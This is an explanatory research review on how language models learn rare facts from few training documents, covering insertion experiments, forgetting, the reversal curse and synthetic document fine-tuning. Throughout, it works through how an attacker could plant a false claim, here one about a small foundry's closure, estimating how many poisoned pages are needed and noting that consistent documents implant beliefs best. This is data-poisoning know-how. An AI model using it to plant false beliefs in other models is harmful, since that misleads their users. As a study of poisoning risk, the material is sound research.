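The junk biographies are the closest thing to niche facts in these experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li say each person appears in them 0.2 times on average in one setup, although the proportions they describe work out at about 1.4. They call the model's ability to learn from this text negligible. The remark is in a footnote, with no separate measurement, but it suggests that a single page may not be enough to teach a model a fact.

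Having few exposures is probably only part of what makes obscure facts hard to learn. He and colleagues found that all their models were worse at memorising facts about entities that appear in few other facts, even though their training method returned more often to whatever was difficult for the model. A model that has already learned a lot about a town and its industries may learn another fact about them more easily.

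### A threshold for rare sources

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, recalled almost none of them when they made up 25% of the text, and began to improve steadily only when their share passed 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text to 80% when they made up 40%.

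Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues kept training the smaller model until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy was still near zero, so the number of exposures alone doesn't determine what a model learns.

Their explanation treats the model as a knapsack with limited space. Suppose that storing a fact takes *h* bits and saves *h* bits of prediction error each time the fact comes up. The saving per bit of storage is then simply the frequency of the fact. The model could use the same bit to predict the rest of the text slightly better. In a small model, each extra bit is worth a lot for general language, so an ideal learner would spend nothing on rare facts. A large model has already captured the most useful patterns, and at some size the rare fact becomes the better use of the next bit. If the error on web text falls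 with model size *M* in proportion to *M*^−α, the lowest frequency worth storing is

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283. The exponent they measured was 1.152.

Under this formula, whether an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training set depends on how the developer scales up. With those two exponents, it predicts that a model ten times larger can learn facts that are 14 to 19 times rarer. If its training set is also ten times larger, the number of documents needed falls by 30% to 50%. If only the training set grows tenfold, the number also rises tenfold, so the attacker needs the same share as before.

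The formula gives a rough estimate for Hallowby. At the 30% threshold, each biography appeared about once per 107 million tokens in the smallest model's training data. Three pages in 3 trillion tokens is once per trillion, about 9,400 times rarer. By the formula, a model would need between 90 and 200 billion parameters before the story of the flood became worth storing. Some current models are larger than that. But this extrapolates a line fitted to small models to models more than a thousand times larger, and a similar extrapolation produced the quintillion-parameter estimate for BLOOM. The calculation is a reason not to apply the near-zero results to the largest models, but it doesn't establish that those models would learn the story.

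Gu and colleagues also found that removing facts from the training data could raise a model's accuracy. When they trained a 410-million-parameter model on a random half of the biographies, accuracy rose from near zero to 37%, because each remaining biography appeared twice as often. Accuracy was near zero when they kept 62.5% of them. The biographies all share one format, and the researchers warn that the jump may be less visible in mixed material such as Wikipedia, where some facts are harder to learn than others. They still expect each fact to have a threshold.

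### Five documents in 65,000 steps

The knapsack theory describes a model that has finished learning, however long that takes. A real model meets a niche page a few times and then moves on. Suppose that it trains on 260 billion tokens, about what a common rule of thumb (20 tokens per parameter) suggests for 13 billion parameters. Assume also that it processes 4 million tokens between one adjustment of the weights and the next. Training then takes

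260 billion / 4 million = 65,000 steps

Five documents spread evenly over the training run arrive 13,000 steps apart. With 250 documents, the gap would be 260 steps. A document of 1,000 tokens makes up 0.025% of the text in the step where it appears.

Developers normally shuffle the data, so the real gaps between documents are uneven. There is about a 27% chance that at least two of the five documents fall within 1,000 steps of each other. A second pass through the data doubles the exposures to ten but also doubles the steps to 130,000, so the average gap stays the same.

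The gaps between exposures to a fact matter because models lose part of what they gain from each exposure. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this loss in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* by inserting invented passages only 100 training steps apart.

### When false documents compete with true ones

Suppose now that the model does learn from every relevant document, and that *m* of them give a false answer while *k* give the honest one. If it assigns probability *q* to the false answer, the total penalty over these documents is

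−m ln q − k ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at

q = m / (m + k)

These numbers illustrate how competition between pages might work and don't come from a real model. If the false claim that Edith Marl burned the foundry down for the insurance appears on five new pages, and the true account that it flooded appears on three, the false answer's share is 5/8, or 62.5%. If 250 false pages compete with 10,000 accurate ones on a well-covered subject, the false answer's share is 250/10,250, or 2.4%. A system that always gave its most probable answer would always give the false answer about the foundry but never the one about the well-covered subject, even though the second attacker wrote fifty times as many pages.

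The formula ignores how plausible each claim is to begin with. A model trained on accounts of thousands of business failures may assign a lower probability to an insurance fire than to a flood before it has seen any page on Hallowby. A simple way to represent this is to add imaginary documents, say one for the fire and nine for the flood. The false share then drops from 62.5% to 6/18, or 33%. Adding the same ten documents to the well-covered subject leaves its share at 2.4%. Prior expectations therefore matter most when there are few real documents, and a believable lie about Hallowby would be easier to plant than a strange one. Experiments that plant false claims can test how far this holds for real models.

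An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li suggests that a page may also count for more if it is on a site full of learnable facts than if it is on a site full of noise. Junk data reduced their model's capacity by a factor of 20, but only by a factor of 2 when they put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia. The model was not told in advance which source was valuable. However, the experiment tested how much the model stored, not which of two conflicting claims it repeated.

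Variation in wording also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model trained on only one wording of each biography can recite it but can almost never use it to answer a question. Five copies of one false article might therefore have less effect than five articles that make the same false claim in different words, and the three accurate pages about the flood might have less effect if two of them copy the first.

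The order of the documents may matter because the effect of each one fades as training continues. A false page that appears near the end of training could outweigh an accurate one from near the beginning, but someone who publishes on the open web doesn't control when the page will appear in training. If none of the eight pages appears often enough to have a lasting effect, the shares don't matter, and the model answers from what it has learned about foundries in general.

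## Experiments that insert invented facts during training

Outsiders can seldom count how many times a model has been trained on a real fact. An invented fact appears in no earlier text, so researchers can control the count by choosing how often to add it to the training data.

Some invented facts can be guessed. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, generated biographies of fictional people, and models that had never seen the biographies could guess some of the nationalities from the names alone. Inserted text can also match something already in the corpus. To keep their counts exact, the researchers removed 7,540 training documents that overlapped with the inserted text, which included real book passages as well as the biographies.

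### What one exposure does

In 2024, Chang and colleagues resumed the training of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at various points in training. They mixed 120 invented passages into the ordinary text. GPT-4 wrote the passages in the style of Wikipedia, about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The researchers inserted 40 of the passages once, 40 ten times in identical wording, and 40 ten times in varied wording, with repetitions every 100 training steps.

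The researchers tested the model on each passage with 15 unfinished sentences. Five were exact sentences from the passage, five were rewordings, and five required the model to combine several statements from the passage. For Hallowby, an exact sentence might be "Edith Marl sold her bell patterns to a maker of ___" and a reworded one "The firm that bought the foundry's patterns made ___". The researchers recorded the log-probability the model gave to each missing phrase.

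Each exposure raised this log-probability almost at once, even for the sentences that required combining statements. The gain was largest for exact sentences and smallest for those that required combining statements. It took up to about 50 steps to peak, because the training procedure spreads the effect of each batch over several updates, and then it shrank. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller model.

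A model can assign an answer a higher log-probability and still be unlikely to give it. Each increase of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7, so if "ships' fittings" started at one in a million, its log-probability would have to rise by about 13 for the phrase to become more likely than not. Chang and colleagues didn't have the models write answers, so their results show that one exposure makes a fact more probable, but not that the model can then use it.

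Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested how much of a text a model could reproduce after training on it once. They took 256-token sequences from web text published after the Pythia models' training data had been collected, and inserted each sequence into a single training batch. Then they prompted the model with pieces of the sequence and counted how many tokens in a row it continued correctly. At best, the 6.9-billion-parameter model continued about 12 tokens, roughly a short clause. When they shuffled the tokens, the figure was about five. These results are for batches of 128 sequences, and larger batches gave shorter matches.

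They also examined text that this model could recite even though it seemed very rare in the training data. Either a search for exact strings missed variants of the text, or an earlier checkpoint could already produce the text before being trained on it. Just over half of these examples followed a template, with the variable parts usually supplied in the prompt. A chatbot that recites an obscure page may likewise be filling in a familiar pattern.

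### Forgetting between exposures

Chang and colleagues then measured how much of the peak gain remained as ordinary training continued. The remaining fraction fell roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of time:

fraction lost between *t*₁ and *t*₂ ≈ *a* · log₁₀(*t*₂ / *t*₁)

They call this a power law, although the formula is logarithmic. For the 7-billion-parameter model at its middle checkpoint, *a* was 0.25 for exact sentences from passages repeated word for word. The model therefore lost about a quarter of its peak gain between 10 and 100 steps after the last exposure, and another quarter between 100 and 1,000 steps. The gain faded a little more slowly for passages in varied wording, with *a* at 0.21.

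If the line continued, the whole gain would disappear after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. Chang and colleagues call this interval the learnability threshold. They suggest that a fact that recurs less often than this can never build up enough probability for the model to give it as an answer, however long training lasts.

In the earlier example of a 65,000-step training run, five evenly spaced documents arrive 13,000 steps apart. By this formula, only about 7% of the gain from one document would remain when the next arrived. With 250 documents, 260 steps apart, about half would remain. Three Hallowby pages in 3 trillion tokens would be a trillion tokens apart. That gap exceeds 16 of the 18 thresholds the researchers estimated for the 7-billion-parameter model.

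These estimates are shaky because the researchers followed the forgetting for only about 1,500 steps. They warn that the true threshold may differ and probably varies with the type of fact. The threshold also depends on model size. Under the same conditions, it was about 40 billion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model and 105 billion for the larger one. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters might retain rare facts for much longer than either.

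Batch size had an even bigger effect. Reducing it from 2,048 sequences to 128 lowered the threshold for the 7-billion-parameter model from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Developers usually pretrain large models with very large batches, which should help the models retain rare facts.

### Dilution in Hubble

Wei and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so they could measure what remained at the end of a full training run instead of extrapolating. They built eight models, one for each combination of size (1 or 8 billion parameters), amount of filtered web text (100 or 500 billion tokens) and version of the data (standard or "perturbed"). The perturbed version had biographies, book passages, chats and test questions inserted into the ordinary text.

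The researchers randomly assigned each inserted item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the assignment was random, items that appeared 256 times were, on average, not inherently easier to learn than items that appeared once. Together, the insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

Each invented biography gave a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and long random identifier. To test recall, the researchers had the model fill in one missing detail, either by choosing from a list of ten candidates (15 for email addresses) or by writing it. After training on 100 billion tokens that included 16 copies of each biography, the 8-billion-parameter model was nearly always right when the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography, but much less accurate when the prompt gave only the person's name.

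A question about Hallowby is closer to the name-only test, because a user who asks why the foundry closed doesn't include the rest of the parish newsletter in the question. The near-perfect score at 16 copies shows that the model stored the details, but the model would answer an ordinary question about them less well than that score suggests.

The 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly every test when the same number of copies was diluted in 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. With 16 copies, the average gap between them is about 3,000 training steps in the smaller corpus and 15,000 in the larger one. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. This seems to conflict with the finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in models trained on very different amounts of text.

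Their experiment shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. If only a text's share of the corpus mattered, 80 copies in the larger corpus would work as well as 16 in the smaller one, but a comparison of two corpus sizes can't establish so exact a rule. The forgetting formula of Chang and colleagues suggests that dilution could weaken the learning of rare texts much more than that of common ones. If the gap between exposures grew from 260 steps to 1,300, the fraction of each gain that survived until the next exposure would drop from about 50% to 32%. If the gap grew from 13,000 steps to 65,000, the fraction would drop from 7% to nothing.

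For the models trained on 500 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues also measure how easily the inserted texts can be told apart from similar texts that they left out of training. The score is the chance that the model predicts a randomly chosen inserted text better than a randomly chosen left-out one. A score of 0.5 means no difference, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Text and model size | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
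|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies, 1 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies, 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Passages from little-read books, 1 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Passages from little-read books, 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After one copy, even the larger model is barely above chance. The standard model, which saw none of the biographies, scores between 0.49 and 0.52 on the same comparisons, so some of the larger model's small margin over chance may be noise. At 16 copies, the biographies are easier to detect than the book passages. But the test measures familiarity, and a biography can be predictable to a model that can't answer a question about the person.

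In these figures, the larger model needs about a quarter as many copies as the smaller one to reach a similar score. The formula from Gu and colleagues predicts about a tenth as many for the same two sizes. The two measures differ too much for this gap to refute the formula, but the gap is a reason to be wary of using the formula to predict what a model a hundred times larger would learn.

The number of copies needed also depends on the test. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage made its text measurably more predictable to the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. It took 16 copies to measurably improve the model's ability to continue a passage word for word for 100 tokens when given 50. In a test with pairs of sentences that had the same meaning, models began to prefer the version in their training data after as few as 4 copies.

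A single copy did help in some cases. The researchers inserted trivia questions with their answers, and models trained on 100 billion tokens answered more of these questions correctly after one exposure. This is the most favourable case for one exposure, because the corpus was small and the inserted text had the same form as the test. Ordinary documents, such as a parish newsletter, wouldn't normally contain the user's question followed by its answer.

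Related text elsewhere in the corpus did little to help models memorise passages. Wei and colleagues found no noticeable difference in how easily the 1-billion-parameter model memorised passages from popular and less popular books, and only a slight difference for the larger model. They had expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorise because the web discusses those books more. However, a study by He and colleagues found that facts about poorly connected entities are harder to learn, so background knowledge may matter more for facts than for exact wording.

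Rare sequences also remained harder to recall than frequent ones when Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, altered the training penalty to encourage memorisation.

### Early and late in training

To test timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Two received all the insertions in either the first or the second half of training, and four received them in a single quarter. The model that received them in the first quarter hadn't memorised them by the end of training, while the one that received them in the last quarter memorised more than a model that had seen the same insertions throughout training.

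The copies were equally close together in both cases, so spacing can't explain the difference. Checkpoints saved during training showed that memorisation of texts with 256 copies rose until the model had seen all the copies, then declined. A small model may therefore forget a text even after hundreds of exposures if they all come early in training.

A model can also become worse at learning new facts as its training continues. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) took OLMo checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and trained them further on medical abstracts. During this training, they inserted a set of invented passages ten times, adapted from those of Chang and colleagues. Later checkpoints improved less on the invented facts, relative to their starting performance, and lost more of their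 accuracy on six general tests.

Their explanation concerns a part of the model called the feed-forward layers. In each of these layers, the model combines many stored vectors, giving each one a weight that depends on the input. Kim and colleagues averaged the size of these weights over a sample of text and converted them into shares *p* that add up to one. Knowledge entropy is then

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

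added up over all the layers. It is high if the model draws on many stored vectors and low if it relies on a few. Knowledge entropy fell steadily during pretraining, and it correlated closely with how much a checkpoint could learn (0.94). The researchers suspect that when a few vectors do most of the work, new facts keep overwriting what those vectors already hold.

Many things change during training, so a correlation across checkpoints is weak evidence of a cause. Kim and colleagues therefore strengthened the least active half of the vectors in the final checkpoint. The modified checkpoint generally learned more and forgot less, which supports their explanation. But it still did worse than an earlier checkpoint with similar knowledge entropy, so low entropy is probably only part of the cause.

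Other studies disagree about how learning changes over training. Chang and colleagues found that the immediate gain from an exposure was about the same at all three checkpoints they tested. Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints could recite longer stretches of inserted text after 20 or 40 exposures. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues' latest checkpoint came after 80,000 steps, whereas Kim and colleagues used models trained for more than 550,000. Huang and colleagues also measured recall of exact wording, and a model that is better at English can reconstruct more of a text while remembering less of it.

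The decline in learning is consistent with the timing result from Hubble. A page that appears late in training may produce a smaller gain than an early one but still influence the finished model more, because much less training follows to weaken its effect.

### Learning the wording and learning the answer

A model that can recite a sentence may still be unable to use the information in it. Allen-Zhu and Li found this with biographies that appeared in only one wording. The later experiments help explain how varied wording makes a difference.

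In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, identical copies produced a larger immediate gain than reworded ones on every type of test sentence. But the models forgot the identical copies faster, and by the end of the measurements the two groups had improved by similar amounts. Models trained on reworded copies did almost as well on reworded test sentences as on exact ones, while models trained on identical copies did better on exact ones.

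Wei and colleagues tested this over a full training run by training two further models on 100 billion tokens, with the repeated copies of each invented biography replaced by different paraphrases from GPT-4.1-mini. A biography that had appeared 64 times in identical words now appeared in 64 versions, each containing all the same details. With the rest of the biography in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases chose the right detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on identical copies. When the prompt contained only the name, the model trained on paraphrases was more accurate for heavily repeated biographies.

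Varied wording therefore seems to help most when the question contains few reminders of the source, which is how people usually ask about niche subjects. Model size also mattered. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases couldn't write out the details at all, although it could sometimes pick them from a list.

Reworded copies of the history society's page could therefore teach a model the story of the flood better than the same number of identical copies, even though they add no independent evidence for it. De-duplication may also miss the reworded copies.

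Paraphrasing didn't help with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge. Models trained on paraphrases of the questions scored no better than chance on the originals. This may be because a question paired with the letter of its answer teaches the model little except that pairing, whereas each paraphrase of a biography restates the same link between a person and a detail.

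A model may learn some details in a document and miss others. In the biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model could produce the random identifier when the prompt included all the preceding text, but not from the name alone. It did better with email addresses. From a short prompt, details near the end of a biography were generally harder to recall than those near the beginning. Testing for a single marker is therefore a risky way to tell whether a document had any effect. A model that doesn't remember who bought the patterns may still have learned from the same page that the casting pit flooded, and the page could instead have taught it the buyer but not the flood.

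Models were also poor at learning facts that a text only implies. The inserted texts included chats between people with assigned personalities, such as a keen dancer who dislikes country music. The models memorised the chats but did little better than chance at choosing which of ten personality descriptions matched a username. When given a description instead, they picked the correct username from ten candidates at most 34% of the time, a result reached with chats that had appeared 64 times.

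Inserted text can also affect answers to questions it doesn't address. Wei and colleagues found that perturbed models gave higher probability to invented biographies they had never seen, because they had learned the general style from the inserted ones. The researchers also used many pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a small change reverses the correct answer. After training on one sentence from each pair, the models did worse on the other than on completely unfamiliar examples. They had apparently learned an answer and applied it where the wording was similar but the facts were different. Similarly, a model with a weak memory of Hallowby's flood might wrongly report a flood at another foundry with a similar history.

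### One exposure, a few and hundreds

How much a model retains of an invented fact depends on how many times it sees the fact during training. A single exposure usually leaves too weak a trace to produce an answer, except perhaps when the text already has the form of the question. After 4 to 16 exposures, models with a few billion parameters begin to recognise the wording and can recover many details when given a helpful prompt, provided the corpus is small. Hundreds of exposures produce reliable memorisation, though not if they all come early in training.

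Three Hallowby pages fall into the middle range by count, but not by frequency. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is one copy per 6 billion tokens, while three pages in 3 trillion is one page per trillion, about 160 times rarer. All the models in these experiments had at most 8.3 billion parameters, and larger models learn from fewer exposures. It is therefore doubtful that a small model would learn the story from three pages, but the experiments don't show whether the largest current models could.

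| Study | Model size (parameters) | Exposures | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 1 and 7 billion | 1, or 10 at intervals of 100 steps | The missing phrase became more probable after each exposure, then gradually less so |
| Huang and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 1 | About 12 consecutive tokens of new text at best |
| Kim and colleagues | 1 and 7 billion | 10 | Later checkpoints improved less on invented facts and forgot more |
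| Wei and colleagues, 500 billion tokens | 8 billion | 1 | Biographies were barely more familiar than unseen ones |
| Wei and colleagues, 100 billion tokens | 8 billion | 16 | Nearly every missing detail when the prompt gave most of the biography, far fewer from the name alone |
| Wei and colleagues, 500 billion tokens | 1 and 8 billion | 256 | Inserted biographies and book passages were almost perfectly distinguishable from unseen ones |
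| Wei and colleagues, 100 billion tokens | 1 billion | Up to 256, all in the first quarter of training | The finished model had not memorised the texts |

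## Whether a model can build a coherent account from few documents

A small model can learn to recite an invented fact after hundreds of exposures, but to give a coherent account it must also combine facts. Suppose a model has learned that the casting pit flooded and that Edith Marl sold her bell patterns to a maker of ships' fittings. A user might ask whether the foundry could have reopened once the pit had dried out. The answer isn't on any of the three pages, so the model has to infer from the flood and the sale that Marl could have repaired the pit but no longer had the patterns for her bells.

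Researchers have mostly studied this ability by fine-tuning models that had already finished pretraining, so their document counts are probably too low for pretraining.

### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. One set put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another put the description first. Each set had 30 facts, each worded 30 ways, making 900 short documents.

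When the question followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 model was right 96.7% of the time for facts with the description first and 50.0% for facts with the name first. When the question reversed the order, accuracy fell to 0.1% and zero, respectively. For facts learned name first, a description made the correct name no more probable than a random one. The researchers call this failure to learn "B is A" from training on "A is B" the reversal curse. Smaller models had the same problem, and so did a model trained on a dataset more than ten times as large. Yet GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement in its prompt.

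If all three Hallowby pages contain the phrase "Edith Marl, the last owner of the foundry", a model might be able to answer "Who was Edith Marl?" but not "Who last owned the foundry?", even though both questions rely on the same fact.

The reversal curse results partly from how developers train models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on one such test, while Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the problem by training on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. They argue that even trillions of tokens of ordinary training don't remove it, because most facts are rare. The problem may be smaller in current models. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 scored only about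 nine percentage points lower when the question reversed the order of the source. Those facts came from Wikipedia, though, and many of them probably appear elsewhere on the web in the opposite order, which may not be true of facts about a bell foundry with only three pages about it.

### The same documents in training and in the prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt.

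After fine-tuning on the celebrity facts, the model answered almost no reversed questions correctly, although it had only four names to choose from. It always chose names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the question. When the whole training set was put in the prompt instead, the model was nearly always right.

Another test required the model to combine two statements. For example, given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, it had to pick out the conclusion that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning on the statements beat chance, perhaps because word associations alone lead to the right answer for some forms of argument, but putting the statements in the prompt worked much better.

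The richest test used a real hierarchy of 110 kinds of animals and objects, with nonsense words replacing the real ones, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". The researchers spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. This time fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance even on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts help, because a model that has learned that eagles have wings has some basis for classing eagles as birds, even if it only ever read "birds include eagles". Putting the facts in the prompt still gave better results overall than fine-tuning.

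For the categories most like a niche subject, the articles stated only one fact, the broader category each belonged to. In principle, a model could infer from this that whatever is true of the broader category is also true of the narrower one. Fine-tuned models did poorly on questions about these categories, and putting the articles in the prompt hardly helped. This may be partly because, for their largest datasets, the researchers put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, which could have left out the one relevant article.

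These results come from one model and mostly from nonsense words, which may have made the prompt less effective than it would be with ordinary text. They still suggest a large difference between putting documents in the prompt and training on them. If a search puts all three Hallowby pages in the prompt, the model can connect the flood with the sale of the patterns while it writes, whereas a model that was only trained on those pages may have learned both statements and still fail to connect them.

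### Inferring a fact that no document states

Models can sometimes connect information from separate documents during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance between two cities, such as "City 50337" and Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but no document said so. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances. They then asked the model which city City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt.

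Across five hidden cities, the model named the right city an average of 56% of the time. It also gave 57% probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. So it had connected the distances with what it already knew about a real place.

The model received 5,045 distance statements for each city, far more than the inference logically requires, since someone with a globe could usually find the place from about three. Treutlein and colleagues didn't look for the smallest number that works, and they call the ability unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated facts.

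In this study, fine-tuning worked better than putting the statements in the prompt, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found. Differences between the tasks could explain this. A single distance gives almost no information about which city is meant, and the model had to combine many of them. The researchers also put at most 200 statements in the prompt and didn't let the model write out its reasoning. A page on Hallowby contains a lot of information in a few sentences, much like the statements in the Lampinen experiments, so putting it in the prompt would probably work better than fine-tuning on it.

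The model also already knew Paris, the city it inferred, from countless other documents. In another experiment, it learned simple arithmetic functions from examples of inputs and outputs and could then invert them, which the reversal curse would seem to rule out. The researchers suspect that the model relied on what it already knew about inverting functions. For Hallowby, general knowledge of foundries could help a model infer why the sale of the patterns mattered, but it couldn't reveal the buyer's trade.

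### Rewriting a few texts as many

Training on a source text makes the model more likely to produce those words in that order. It does much less to help the model answer questions that reverse a stated relationship or require combining two paragraphs. Lampinen and colleagues therefore had a model reword and reverse each sentence, and also read the whole collection and write down what followed from each document in combination with the others. When they added these texts to the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model did much better, and on many tests it beat the model that had the original documents in its prompt.

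In 2024 Zitong Yang and colleagues proposed a related method, synthetic continued pretraining, in which a developer resumes a model's pretraining on text that a second model has written from a small set of sources. As Lampinen and colleagues describe it, the second model picks out the entities in the sources and then writes new texts that reason about the links between them.

Suppose the three Hallowby pages contain 3,000 tokens and ten entities, including Edith Marl, the casting pit, the patterns and the buyer. Ten entities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Writing a 500-token text about each pair and each group of three would produce 82,500 tokens, more than 27 times the original. The text about the pit and the patterns could include the explicit statement that repairing the pit wouldn't have been enough to start casting the same bells again.

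The rewritten texts state what the pages only imply, in forms closer to the questions people ask. They may also add errors, since a model that has to write 165 texts from three pages is likely to fill gaps with guesses, which then become training data too. If a developer rewrote part of its training collection this way, three obscure pages could become dozens of texts without any extra work by the people who wrote the pages.

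### One narrative and forty thousand documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used rewriting on a much larger scale to plant false claims. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, further trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. They planted 24 claims, most of them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

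Each claim began as a narrative of several paragraphs about a world in which the claim was true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences. In one narrative, about 300 words long, traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. It included an invented discoverer, a brain-imaging study and a hedge fund's results. A language model then listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and specific documents of each type, which it wrote and revised. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents, averaging about 500 tokens each, so a few hundred words of source material became about 20 million tokens of training data.

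They also added 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without these measures, the model tended to bring up the planted subject in answers to loosely related questions.

Slocum and colleagues asked how deeply the model "believes" a claim, meaning how much it treats the claim like something it learned in ordinary training. They compared fine-tuning with a persuasive instruction in the prompt and with mechanistic editing, which directly changes the weights that link a subject to a fact.

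To test generality, the researchers set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tasks were to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. A model can state a false claim without using it in a later decision, but the fine-tuned models usually applied all but the most absurd claims. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the model trained on the Fibonacci claim cited the invented discoverer and built her theory into its plan. Models trained only on English documents also gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

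Models with the claim in their prompt did about as well on these tests as fine-tuned models, while mechanistic editing did badly. Prompting and fine-tuning gave different results when the researchers challenged the claim. They told each model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had the claim only in their prompt often abandoned it, but most fine-tuned models kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model by citing details from the narrative.

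Longer reasoning made little difference either. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before it answers, on six of the claims and encouraged it to look for contradictions. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one case, the reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but the final answer was still 450°F. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that future training could make models better at questioning what they have learned.

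The third kind of test used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as it processes a statement and predict whether the statement is true. The researchers trained the probes on general knowledge and applied them to the planted claims. For most claims, the probes classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

In a stricter test on a smaller model, researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims and trained new probes to separate false statements from true ones. The probes caught most of the false claims, but this doesn't prove that the model represented them as false. The synthetic documents used far more words expressing surprise than normal web text does, and the probes may have picked up on that style.

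### Which claims took hold

The claims fell into four groups. Egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradict basic knowledge. Subtle claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, sound plausible but are wrong on inspection. The other two groups concern events before and after the end of the model's training data. One such claim is that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.

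Models' belief in egregious claims broke down easily when challenged. A model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Belief in the more plausible claims was much more robust. The strict probes detected none of the claims about events after the cutoff, and only two of the five about events before it.

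The researchers also measured how probable each false claim was for the original model, by having it choose between the true and the false version. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the claims took hold. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 24 claims, but it supports the theoretical prediction that a believable false claim about Hallowby would be easier to plant than a strange one.

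Claims about events after the training cutoff are the closest to claims about a niche subject, because nothing in the training data contradicts them. Their results are also the hardest to interpret. The researchers made many of these claims by denying surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the original model often favoured the false version already. A high score afterwards therefore doesn't show how much the documents contributed.

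### Consistency counted for more than credibility

To find out which features of the documents mattered, Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set. Some documents contradicted the narrative, some mentioned the claim only vaguely, and some contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". A language model then revised the documents with a different goal each time. Making them agree with the narrative improved the results substantially, and so did making them state the claim more directly. Making them look realistic had much less effect.

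The researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none at all, and saw no difference in how well the model adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, though it also made the documents more generic. A notice at the top of each document, warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, weakened the effect only for the egregious claims. The original model recognised the warning when asked about it, but fine-tuning on the documents still had an effect.

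A likely explanation is that consistent documents all make the same answer more probable. If one text says the foundry was burned for the insurance money, another blames a lightning strike and a third is vague, each raises the probability of a different answer. The names of the people quoted don't change which answer a text makes more probable.

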